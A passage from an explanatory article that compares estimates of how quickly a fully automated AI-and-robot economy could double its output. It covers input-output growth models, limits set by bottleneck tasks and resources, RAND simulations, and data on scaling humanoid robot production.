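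Binder makes a similar calculation with a cheaper robot, which costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock. It pays for itself in six weeks. Nearly all of the difference from Forethought's five months comes from the assumed price of the robot. Because the result depends so heavily on one uncertain price, it is a poor guide to growth. The calculation also values the robot's work at current wages, which are high partly because workers are scarce. Once there are many robots, an extra one will earn less. The payback time shows that firms would want to buy robots, but it is weak evidence of how fast a whole economy could make them.

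Forethought puts less weight on this method than on the factory ratio. (Its summary table inverts both ratios, dividing yearly value by cost, but the calculations in the text use cost divided by yearly value.) The note's conclusion is also inconsistent, with the first doublings taking "on the order of a year" in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Either would be faster than the latest doubling of the world's robots, which took six years.

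### Counting the suppliers

An input-output table accounts for the missing suppliers. Each column lists the purchases that go into one unit of an industry's product, and official statistics on equipment and buildings then show how much capital the industry needs. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

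An economy with two industries, machines and materials, shows how the recipes determine growth. Making one unit of machines uses up 0.1 units of machines (tools and spare parts, for example) and 0.3 units of materials. Making one unit of materials uses up 0.1 units of machines and 0.2 units of materials. To produce one unit a year, the machine industry also needs 0.8 units of machines as capital, and the materials industry needs 0.6 units of machines. A tenth of this capital wears out each year, and nobody consumes anything.

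To make 100 machines a year, the economy has to make 37.5 units of materials, of which the machine industry uses 30 and the materials industry itself uses 7.5. The yearly accounts are below.

| | Machine industry | Materials industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | 100 machines | 37.5 materials | – |
| Materials used up | 30 | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| Machines used up | 10 | 3.75 | 13.75 |
| Machines needed as capital | 80 | 22.5 | 102.5 |
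| Capital worn out in a year | 8 | 2.25 | 10.25 |

Of the 100 new machines, 13.75 go into production and 10.25 replace worn-out capital. The other 76 add to a stock of 102.5, so the growth rate is 76/102.5, or 0.74 a year, and the economy doubles in about 11 months.

Counting only the machine industry makes the doubling time three months too short, because the materials industry also needs machines to run and has to expand at the same pace. The machine industry makes 100 machines with a capital of 80, uses up 10 and replaces 8, which leaves 82 for growth. That would give a growth rate of 1.03 a year and a doubling time of eight months. The car factory comparison contains the same error on a larger scale.

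With hundreds of industries, nobody can find the right mix by hand. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. Write x for the list of every industry's output, A for the table of inputs they use up, B for the capital they need and D for the yearly replacement of worn-out capital. If nobody consumes anything, then:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

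The terms on the right side of the equation are current production, replacement and expansion, the only three uses of output. In the fastest-growing mix, every industry grows at the same rate g. An industry that grew more slowly would soon hold back the others, and one that grew faster would waste some of its capital. The equation has such a solution with positive output for every industry, and its g is the maximum sustainable growth rate, which economists call the von Neumann growth rate.

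### Binder's calculation for the United States

Binder applied this method to the 2017 table of 402 American industries and estimated roughly one doubling a year. The calculation, detailed in the technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses the 398 industries that have a matching product in the table.

For capital, Binder used official estimates of the equipment and buildings that each industry owns, divided into about 60 types, from trucks and metalworking machinery to warehouses. Binder then added public roads, water systems and power stations, because private firms also depend on them. This raised the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value each year and structures 2–4%.

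To replace the workers, Binder then has each industry buy computing in proportion to its wage bill, and industries with physical work also buy robots. A $30,000 robot body replaces about four full-time workers because it works nearly all the time. A $425,000 share of a data centre replaces about 130 workers. Binder's figure for the computing needed to match one human brain is one of the least certain inputs, because it comes from an earlier estimate whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

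The growth rate also depends on how many hours plants run. Most stand idle for part of the week, but robots don't need time off. The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times, in months. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it. "Around the clock" allows for maintenance and cooling, while "every hour" is a theoretical limit with no stops.

| Costs included | Current hours | Around the clock | Every hour |
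|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fuel that need twice the capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output consumed | 36 | 26 | 15 |

The second row supports Forethought's guess about labour. Paying for robots and computing slows growth by about 8% at current hours, and running plants around the clock raises it by about 40%. Robots add little cost in this model because the growing economy needs so few of them. Robots make up 1.4% of its output and data centres 0.5%, while construction makes up 19.5% and machinery 17.1%.

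Robots and computing could cost much more than Binder assumes. In the AI Frontiers essay for general readers, Binder writes that even a tenfold increase would not significantly affect the growth rate, but the technical series shows a larger effect. With robot bodies ten times as expensive and ten times as much computing per worker, the doubling time rises from 11 months to 18 if work runs around the clock, and from 15 months to 25 at current working hours. These doubling times are still very short by historical standards, but longer than "roughly every year".

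Other rich countries give similar results to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using a coarser table of 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data are unreliable, doubling times range from about a year in France to 1.8 years in Germany, with an average of 1.3. The United States also takes 1.3 years, slightly longer than in the detailed version, because merging industries hides the differences between them. The calculation doesn't include China, the other country in most arms-race scenarios. In a reply to readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder said there were no reliable Chinese data to be found, but expected a somewhat faster rate there because production uses more labour and less machinery.

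All three sources arrive at about a year, but not independently. Forethought credits Binder and another researcher with suggesting its factory ratio, Binder thanks Forethought's Tom Davidson for comments, and *AI 2027* basically agrees with Forethought's treatment and refers readers to it. Binder's calculation deserves the most weight because it counts the suppliers and publishes its inputs, so a critic can change an assumption and see how the result changes.

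### Delays and consumption

A factory under construction uses up steel and machinery but makes nothing. In a slow-growing economy this hardly matters, but when output doubles every year, materials tied up for a year could otherwise have become twice as many. If new capital takes T years to start working, the formula with everything reinvested becomes:

g = (Y/K)e^(−gT) − d

The growth rate now appears on both sides of the equation, because each month of delay reduces growth more when the economy is growing faster. In the two-industry economy, where Y/K is 0.84, a six-month delay raises the doubling time from 11 months to about 15, and a two-year delay raises it to 25.

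Long delays also reduce the benefit of better machines. With no delay, doubling the output of every machine in that economy would cut the doubling time from 11 months to about five. With a two-year delay, it would cut the doubling time only from 25 months to 16. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* derives that, in an economy with a single industry, the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of machine productivity when delays are about as long as the doubling time or longer. Very short doubling times therefore depend on fast construction as well as productive machines.

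Most factories take one to two years to build. Tesla's factory in Shanghai took 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish large buildings in three to six months. The average wait between materials arriving and the building opening is about half the construction time, since the last materials arrive shortly before the opening. The table above assumes an average wait of six months for structures (about a year of construction) and one month for equipment.

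Binder's claim that the economy would still double in well under two years holds even with much longer delays. If the average wait is two years for structures (about four years of construction) and six months for equipment, doubling takes 18 months with plants running around the clock. That estimate excludes the higher mining and fuel costs, as well as consumption, which has a larger effect than any realistic delay.

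If half of net output goes to people or weapons, g halves and the doubling time doubles. Binder's figure of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output therefore implies about ten months with full reinvestment, close to the result for plants that run around the clock without construction delays. Including the delays and the more expensive mining would raise the 20 months to about 28. The 26 months in the last row of the table comes instead from a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. Binder doubts that any such model predicts saving well in an economy changing this fast, and production data cannot resolve the question.

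### What the one-year figure leaves out

The car factory estimate leaves out every supplier. The factory ratio counts manufacturers' capital but not that of the power stations and mines that supply them, and its average includes goods that cannot make machines. The payback time calculation assumes that robots will keep earning human wages.

Binder's method includes suppliers but assumes they use the same inputs as in 2017, including the offices and driver's cabs that an economy without workers wouldn't need. When Binder revised the inputs using only existing or past production methods, the doubling time fell to between four and eight months. The official capital figures cover only about 70 broad industries, so the method gives each of its 398 industries the average for its group. One reader suspected that advanced computer chips would slow growth, because they are complex to make and production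 is slow to expand. Binder thought this unlikely, since chips are a small part of the capital required, but conceded that the data for a larger industry could hide the problem. Learning curves and scarce inputs could move the growth rate further in either direction.

A harder objection concerns the assumption of full automation. Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which every task is essential and one task is a poor substitute for another. Total production then stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts, because the slowest tasks, which they call weak links, limit it. In the growth formula, Y/K falls as the economy adds machines without automating the remaining work.

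Binder answers that people freed from automated tasks can move to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, by which time Binder expects machines to have learned the last tasks too. This argument works for tasks that displaced workers can learn quickly, but it is weaker for tasks that need rare skills. It also assumes that machines could learn the last few tasks in that time.

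The two sides are also partly measuring different things. Jones and Tonetti count services in total production, whereas the fast-growing economy Binder describes makes mostly machinery, metal and buildings. If people want a human babysitter or a live singer, the supply of those services limits how much better off they can become, but it doesn't stop a steelworks from expanding.

GDP behaves more like Jones and Tonetti's total, because it weights each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose manufactured goods make up 20% of spending and human services make up 80%. If the output of goods doubles in a year while services stay the same, real GDP grows by about 20%. If goods then become so cheap that they make up only 5% of spending, the next doubling adds about 5%, so GDP has risen by about a quarter while the output of goods has quadrupled.

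Binder's growth rate avoids this problem because every industry in the fastest-growing mix expands at the same pace. Steel, electricity and excavators all double together, so the total doubles whatever prices one uses to add them up. But the rate describes an economy in which machines make machines and nobody consumes anything. It measures how much such an economy could build but doesn't measure how much of that people would find valuable.

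A reader of the technical series asked who would want so much output, since firms now make things for people to buy, and each person buys only so many cars. Another reader replied that whoever controls the machines could keep expanding them for an arms race, or to remake the world to fit a religion or ideology. The first reader considered these special cases and didn't see why ordinary economic growth would lead to them. The production tables can't be used to settle this, because they cover what industries need in order to grow, not why anyone would choose to expand them. Grilo (2026) made a similar point in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commenting that Binder's work as a whole shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

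An automated economy would also start out growing more slowly than the maximum rate. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output today, compared with 17.1% in Binder's fastest-growing mix, so the economy would first have to expand the industries that make equipment for all the others. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses energy production as a rough measure of the economy's size and finds that the first doubling would take about four years and the second roughly half as long. Even this slower start assumes that AI can do every job from the first day, though hardly any of the robots would exist yet.

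## What could speed the growth up or hold it back

Binder's doubling time of about a year assumes that the economy keeps using 2017 production methods and never runs short of materials. In practice, people and AI would find cheaper ways to build machines, which would speed up growth. But growth would slow if there were tasks the machines could not do or materials they could not get. These limits would apply even after firms had overcome early parts shortages and their own slowness to adopt robots.

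### Learning curves and infinite output

Manufacturers usually make a product more cheaply as they gain experience with it. A learning curve describes this as a fixed percentage fall in unit cost each time cumulative production doubles. If three doublings halve the cost, for example, each one cuts it by about 21%.

Forethought found no trustworthy learning curve for robots, so it compiled estimates for other industries. It also lists a figure for robots from the investment firm ARK Invest, which gave no raw data.

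| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | What has to double |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | Production |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | Production |
| Energy | 2–10 | Production |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | Production |
| Robots (ARK Invest) | 1 | Production |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | Research effort |
| Whole economy | 3 | Research effort |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | Research effort |

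Forethought treats every figure as a number of production doublings, but the last three rows come from a study by Bloom and colleagues that compares technological progress with growth in research effort. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a survey of growth models, also uses the study's figures to relate progress to research effort. The figure of three for the whole economy therefore applies to robots only if robot research grows as fast as robot production.

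Forethought concludes from these estimates that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. When a robot costs half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many a year.

Suppose the number of robots takes 12 months to double at first, and every three doublings halve the doubling time. The first three doublings take 36 months and multiply the robots by eight. The next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine, by which point there are 512 times as many robots as at the start. Because each set of three takes half as long as the one before, the total time approaches 72 months but never passes it:

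36 + 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 72

An unlimited number of doublings would fit into six years. They would fit into two years if the doubling time halved after every doubling, and into ten if it halved after every five.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must fail at some physical limit before that date. Construction time could slow the acceleration even earlier. If new capital always takes six months to start working, halving the cost of machines no longer halves the doubling time. Starting from the same 12-month doubling time, successive sets of three doublings then take about 36, 22, 15 and 10 months, already more than 72 months in total. Growth still accelerates, but the total time grows without limit as more doublings are added, so output stays finite at every date. The prediction of infinite output therefore depends on building times shrinking along with costs.

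### How fast machines could ever reproduce

Forethought also estimates how short the doubling time could become before the Earth ran out of energy for more robots. It calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as companies have built so far. At its middle learning rate, a billionfold increase in production would shorten the doubling time a thousandfold, from a year to about nine hours.

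This estimate counts only humanoid robots, still a tiny industry. Factories, mines and power stations would have to multiply too, and they start from a much larger base. According to Trammell and Korinek, people use energy at slightly less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. Raising that to 5% would allow eight or nine doublings. In the example above, the economy would get there in about five years, with a doubling time of three months instead of nine hours. It could keep growing beyond that point by using energy more efficiently, but each further doubling would require halving the energy used per unit of output.

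Forethought bases its other upper bound on growth speed on biology. Some bacteria populations double in hours, but bacteria may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations can double in days under ideal conditions, while rat populations take about six weeks. Forethought therefore thinks the number of machines could eventually double in days or weeks, probably because the machines would become very small, and small objects are faster to build.

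Flies and rats show that physics allows a complicated object to copy itself quickly, but they are weak evidence about how fast industry could do the same. A fly only has to make another fly, and it eats sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made. A robot economy has to refine its own metal, generate its own power and make its own chips, and the slowest of these industries would limit how fast the whole economy could grow. Forethought similarly warns about its sunlight calculation that one type of equipment with a poor learning curve could hold back the rest.

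### Tasks that machines cannot do

Even with plenty of energy, a robot economy could stall if some essential work still needed people. How badly depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a shoemaker needs one left shoe for every right shoe. At any value below one, the slowest tasks limit total output.

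Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a value of 0.3. They ask what would happen if machines could do an infinite amount of the tasks that now make up a share s of GDP, while everything else stayed the same. Output would be multiplied by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so infinite software would raise output by less than 1%. If cognitive work makes up a third of GDP, infinite cognitive work would raise output by about 19%. Both estimates assume an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, of 0.3. With an elasticity of 0.5, infinite cognitive work would raise output by 50%, and with 0.75 it would more than triple output.

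This calculation leaves workers in their present jobs, whereas Binder's estimate of 20-fold growth with one task in 20 left to people assumes that they can move. One of the models in Trammell and Korinek's survey supports this reasoning. As machines take over more tasks, labour becomes concentrated on the tasks that are left. If machines are plentiful and people do a fraction h of all tasks, output per worker is proportional to:

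h^(−1/(1 − σ))

Reducing h from 1 to 1/20 raises output 20-fold when σ is zero, which is Binder's figure, and 72-fold when σ is 0.3. Binder's figure is therefore conservative as long as workers can move.

But it requires the remaining task to be one-twentieth of the work people do now. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did 81% of all tasks in American private business in 2023. If people's share of tasks fell from the other 19% to 5%, each remaining task would have less than four times as many workers as before. With σ at zero and output doubling every year, that increase in workers would sustain growth for less than two years.

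Retraining would also take time. If the remaining work takes four years to learn and the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, output cannot rise above what the existing specialists can support until the first trainees qualify. Machines that doubled every year could otherwise have multiplied 16-fold in those four years. AI might shorten the training, since Forethought expects it to watch manual workers through cameras and advise them in real time. But some jobs also require a licence or a client's trust, which better instruction would not provide.

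Once the freed workers had all moved, machines would have to take over half of the remaining human work every year to keep output doubling annually. How hard that would be depends on which tasks are left. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may do for decades include comforting a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, only the rewiring resembles work that a growing machine industry would need. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) analyses an economy in which some physical tasks are lasting bottlenecks, but it assumes that such tasks exist without showing that they do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last bottleneck will be the need for people to check what AI has done, even if checking is only 1% of the work. This limit is partly a matter of choice, because owners could build without such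 checks and risk serious mistakes.

### Economists' forecasts and the replies

Jones and Tonetti agree that growth would explode if machines could do every task, but they expect slow growth for decades because their model automates the last tasks slowly. When they base the model on the history of American private business, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. When they assume that the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

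These simulations rest on an estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at their respective tasks. To calculate this, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The slow acceleration in the simulations may still be right, but the historical data do not establish its speed.

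The history of computing shows that enormous progress in some tasks can leave growth unchanged. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, Jones notes in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Yet American growth stayed at about 2% a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that limit it. The history of computing is a poor guide to machines that could do nearly all tasks, because earlier computers could never do that.

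The economist Daron Acemoglu expects even less. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reports his estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, or by less than 0.53% once he allows for tasks that are hard to learn. Binder objects that the estimate essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. This assumption makes the estimate a poor guide to an economy with AI that can direct robots.

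Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises Jones and Tonetti's model for similar reasons. In the model, new ideas improve every task at once, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the tasks holding them back. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers can grow, and its settings come from decades when AI was much weaker. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model with them.

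Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones and Tonetti. The difference is mainly because its author expects automation to happen sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when machines will be able to do the last tasks, which growth models assume or extrapolate from the past.

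### Minerals, energy and pollution

Binder doesn't expect a shortage of minerals to stop the growth. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would slow growth very little. Trammell and Korinek add that rare-earth metals occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so energy would be the main constraint on supplying them. Oil is more of a problem. Binder expects cheap reserves to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, which would take only two or three years if it doubled every year.

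Coal and natural gas would last longer, but burning them would cause climate damage. If emissions doubled every year along with output, the first three years would release as much as ten years at today's rate. The fourth year alone would release more than eleven years' worth.

A robot economy could run on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead. Binder estimates that at today's production costs, this would make the doubling time closer to two years than one. By comparison, doubling the capital needed for mining and fuel adds only about a month in Binder's model. The switch could become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, but the factories that make panels and batteries would first have to expand.

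Trammell and Korinek also doubt that natural resources will stop growth in the foreseeable future, because payments for them make up less than 5% of income and that share is not clearly rising. But even a small share can limit how fast the economy grows. In their model of a fully automated economy with a fixed supply of land, the long-run growth rate equals the rate of technological progress divided by land's share of income. If that share is 5% and technology improves by 1% a year, the economy grows by 20% a year and doubles about every three and a half years. To keep doubling every year, it would need technological progress of about 3.5% a year.

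That model assumes that other inputs can replace land fairly well. Trammell and Korinek note that energy and other resources are often estimated to be hard to replace over short periods and easier to replace over long ones. An economy that doubled every year would have little time to redesign its machines around a scarce input, so resource limits could slow it more than we would expect from resources' present share of income.

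### When growth explodes in economic models

Trammell and Korinek's firmest conclusion is that growth would rise dramatically if machines could replace people throughout production, including in making more machines, even if research still needed people. Growth would be fast but steady with fixed technology, and would keep accelerating if machines kept getting better at making machines. In their illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

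Automating research while production still needs people has a less certain effect. Let A stand for the level of technology and K for the capital that does the research. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to:

A^(−β)K^λ

β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ measures how much extra research effort helps. Growth explodes only if λ is larger than β. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that λ/β is about 1/3 for the economy as a whole, which is too low. It may be about 5 for computer chips, and other researchers estimate that it is above 1 for AI software. Automated research could therefore make growth explode if it resembled chip or software research, but not if it resembled research in the average industry.

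If machines could do both production and research, growth would explode under a much wider range of assumptions, until a fixed resource became scarce. Trammell and Korinek also describe a case close to Binder's, in which machines can make more machines but cannot produce consumer goods and services without people. The stock of machines then grows very fast while consumption rises more slowly.

For robots to replicate themselves, according to Mookherjee and Ray, one unit of robot work must produce more than one new unit of robot work when other equipment is plentiful. Otherwise, human labour still limits how many robots the economy can make. In an older model by Robin Hanson, which Trammell and Korinek summarise, growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year once robots become cheaper than workers, so the economy doubles in less than two years.

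The survey gives conditions for a growth explosion but no probabilities. Trammell and Korinek point out that if an explosion were approaching through ordinary investment, growth should be rising and computers should make up a rapidly growing share of capital, and neither is happening. If automated research set off the explosion, however, there might be very little warning in economic data.

### Why RAND's simulations grow more slowly

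Even a model with fully autonomous AI can produce growth far slower than one doubling a year. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two scenarios for 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps human workers and researchers, while in Agent World it can replace them and copy itself. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different assumptions about AI's cost and ability.

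Agent World's economy grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's, and the median difference was 2.6 points. By 2045 it was 3.55 times as large on average, but a few runs with extreme growth pull that average up. The median difference, compounded over 20 years, would make Agent World only about two-thirds larger. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster because AI agents were scarce and inefficient.

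The table compares these results with the other estimates.

| Estimate | What machines can do | Output invested | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | All work from the start | Nearly all | Physical output doubles in about a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, private business | A slowly rising share of tasks | 20% | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | A quickly rising share of tasks | 20% | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
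| Sytsma, Agent World | All work, if there is enough computing power | 20–30% | 5.8% a year on average to 2045 (median 4.6%) |

Different investment rates explain much of the gap in growth between Sytsma and Binder. With free labour and current working hours, Binder's economy doubles in 14 months if it reinvests everything. If it reinvested only a quarter of its net output, doubling would take 56 months, and growth would fall from about 81% a year to 16%. Sytsma's investment share also has to cover replacing worn-out capital, which would reduce growth further.

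AI workers are also much scarcer in many of Sytsma's runs. Their number depends on how much the economy spends on computing, which ranges from 0.3% to 10% of GDP, and on how many agents each unit of computing can support, which varies a thousandfold. Differences in growth between runs depend more on these two assumptions than on any others. Some runs have fewer than one AI agent for every ten people, so human labour still limits the economy.

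The 20-year average also hides faster growth near the end of the period. In runs where AI agents eventually make up more than 90% of researchers, Agent World is growing faster than Tool World by 2045. The report puts the difference at more than 15 percentage points in one place, at least 25 in another and more than 30 in a third. All three figures are far above the 20-year average but well below the growth needed to double in a year.

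Another difference is that Sytsma measures GDP, which can rise much more slowly than the physical output Binder measures. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argues that economic theory alone is little help in predicting how full automation would affect measured GDP growth.

Some of Sytsma's assumptions favor faster growth. Agent World has no accidents with AI, no unrest over lost jobs and no explicit limit on electricity, and AI can replace human workers perfectly. Sytsma expects that growth would probably be significantly lower if AI and people needed each other to get work done.

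## How quickly the first robots could be built

Doubling every year adds few robots when the starting number is small. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If that output doubled every year, it would take more than twelve years to reach 100 million a year. How soon a robot economy could start therefore depends on how fast ordinary factories run by people could produce the first few million capable robots.

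A lack of money would probably not slow production of the first robots. If a robot repaid its price within months, outside investors would be eager to fund more, so manufacturers would not have to wait for earnings from earlier robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that growth would then depend, at least at first, only on how fast manufacturers could build robots.

### Robot output in 2025 and 2026

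*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how quickly the first robots could be built. It starts from output in 2025 and assumes that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, and that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
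|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If these trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids by 2031. Denain and Rivière consider that number very speculative, because a few thousand robots are easier to double than half a million, and because most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. They trust the quadruped trend more, since customers already use these robots for inspection, security and surveillance. The cheapest quadrupeds now cost about $1,600.

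Humanoid output has roughly kept to the trend in 2026. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, almost four times as many as a year earlier. It counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to the industry news site HumanoidMegaHub. The third-quarter count was about 45% above the quarterly average for the first half, which implies a doubling time of about eight months.

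Other counts for the first half differ by a factor of two. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives 19,100. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites a count of nearly 25,000 by the research firm IDC. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) cites the head of a Chinese industry body, who put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000.

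Much of the gap may come from what each source counts as a humanoid. For example, China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) puts Unitree's 2025 shipments at more than 5,500, excluding robots with two arms on a wheeled base. Small consumer robots make the count even less clear. Zhang's *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (2026) reports that the Chinese company PrimeBOT went from its 5,000th "personal robot" to its 10,000th in two weeks. That is a pace of 130,000 a year, but these robots are for homes, shops and schools, so it is weak evidence of how fast a company could build robots to replace factory workers.

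Few humanoids do such work yet. Entertainment, performance, research and data collection accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehousing for 5%, according to Yang's (2026) *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, which reports on the same research. Together, that is about 4,000 robots. Theme parks, shops and public venues drove most of the growth in the third quarter.

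The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese robot manufacturer, said that humanoids in Chinese factories were only half as efficient as people, according to the German think tank MERICS. In the United States, Agility Robotics reported $174,362 of revenue for the first half of 2026 and sold no robots, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Agility has an order for 1,000 robots at $300,000 each, but the buyer is a related company and the robots will not ship until 2027.

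Most robots cost far less than that. The parts for a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025, while Western companies spend $90,000–100,000 to make each of their early models, according to Bank of America estimates reported by Fortune (2026). The bank expects the Chinese figure to fall below $17,000 by 2030, as world shipments rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. On those numbers, cumulative production would double between six and seven times while the cost of parts halved. In Forethought's estimates, hardware costs halve after at most two and a half doublings, so its forecast of accelerating growth may be too optimistic for humanoids.

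### What wartime production shows

If robots became much more useful, manufacturers would face a demand shock, a sudden, large rise in the quantity buyers want. Denain and Rivière looked for past shocks to the production of complicated goods and measured how much output grew per year before and after each one. A multiplier of 2 means output doubled every year. The last column divides the multiplier after the shock by the multiplier before it.

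| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

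Denain and Rivière use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, which excludes the highest figure, for rubber, and the lowest, for drones. Rubber is an odd case because the industry barely existed before the war, and it took four years to build even with huge government spending.

The drone figures are harder to interpret. Denain and Rivière label them as first-person-view drones, small drones that a pilot steers by video. But growth of 32% a year could hardly have taken production from small workshops to the more than two million a year that they report. The multiplier of 1.32 is close to their trend for drones of all kinds, so it probably describes that wider market. Ukraine's production of first-person-view drones may therefore have grown much faster than the table shows.

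Applying the same speed-up to robots gives doubling times of 10–16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots and 5–8 months for quadrupeds. For humanoids, Denain and Rivière suppose the shock comes at the end of 2027, when output has reached about 200,000 a year and its doubling time has lengthened to nine months. Three years of faster growth would raise output to 10–30 million a year.

To reach that range, humanoid output would have to grow 50- to 150-fold in three years, or 3.7- to 5.3-fold every year. In the table, only American tanks and synthetic rubber grew faster than the lower rate, and nothing reached the higher one. Tanks are also the only product that was already growing fast before its shock, so there is little evidence that a booming industry can speed up in the same proportion as a stagnant one.

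Robots that could replace most manual workers might attract far more investment than any product in the table. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, while a peacetime robot company would have to outbid other buyers for factories and parts.

### Factories and joints

Building new factories would cause the first delay. Tesla built its Shanghai plant quickly, reaching trial production eight months after groundbreaking. Denain and Rivière think a Chinese robot factory could take six to nine months if cost didn't matter, though 10 to 12 months is usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, so refitting an existing car plant would be quicker. Ford converted a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

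To estimate how many factories the world would need, Denain and Rivière start from Agility's RoboFab, which covers 70,000 square feet and makes 150–500 humanoids a year. Agility is aiming for 10,000 a year. At 60% of that target, RoboFab would make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, close to a car factory's 0.1 vehicles. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

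This density is still a guess, since RoboFab would have to raise its output at least twelvefold to reach it. The estimate of 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers is also uncertain, because it comes from battery and car plants. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at its ratio of staff to floor space, 110 million square feet would need almost 800,000 workers, more than six times the upper estimate. Larger factories of this kind should need fewer people per robot, but nobody has run one yet.

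Parts would cause the second delay. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, so each major joint needs a reducer, a set of precise gears that trades speed for force. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers. The table shows how many robots current world production of each part could supply if every unit went to that one type of robot.

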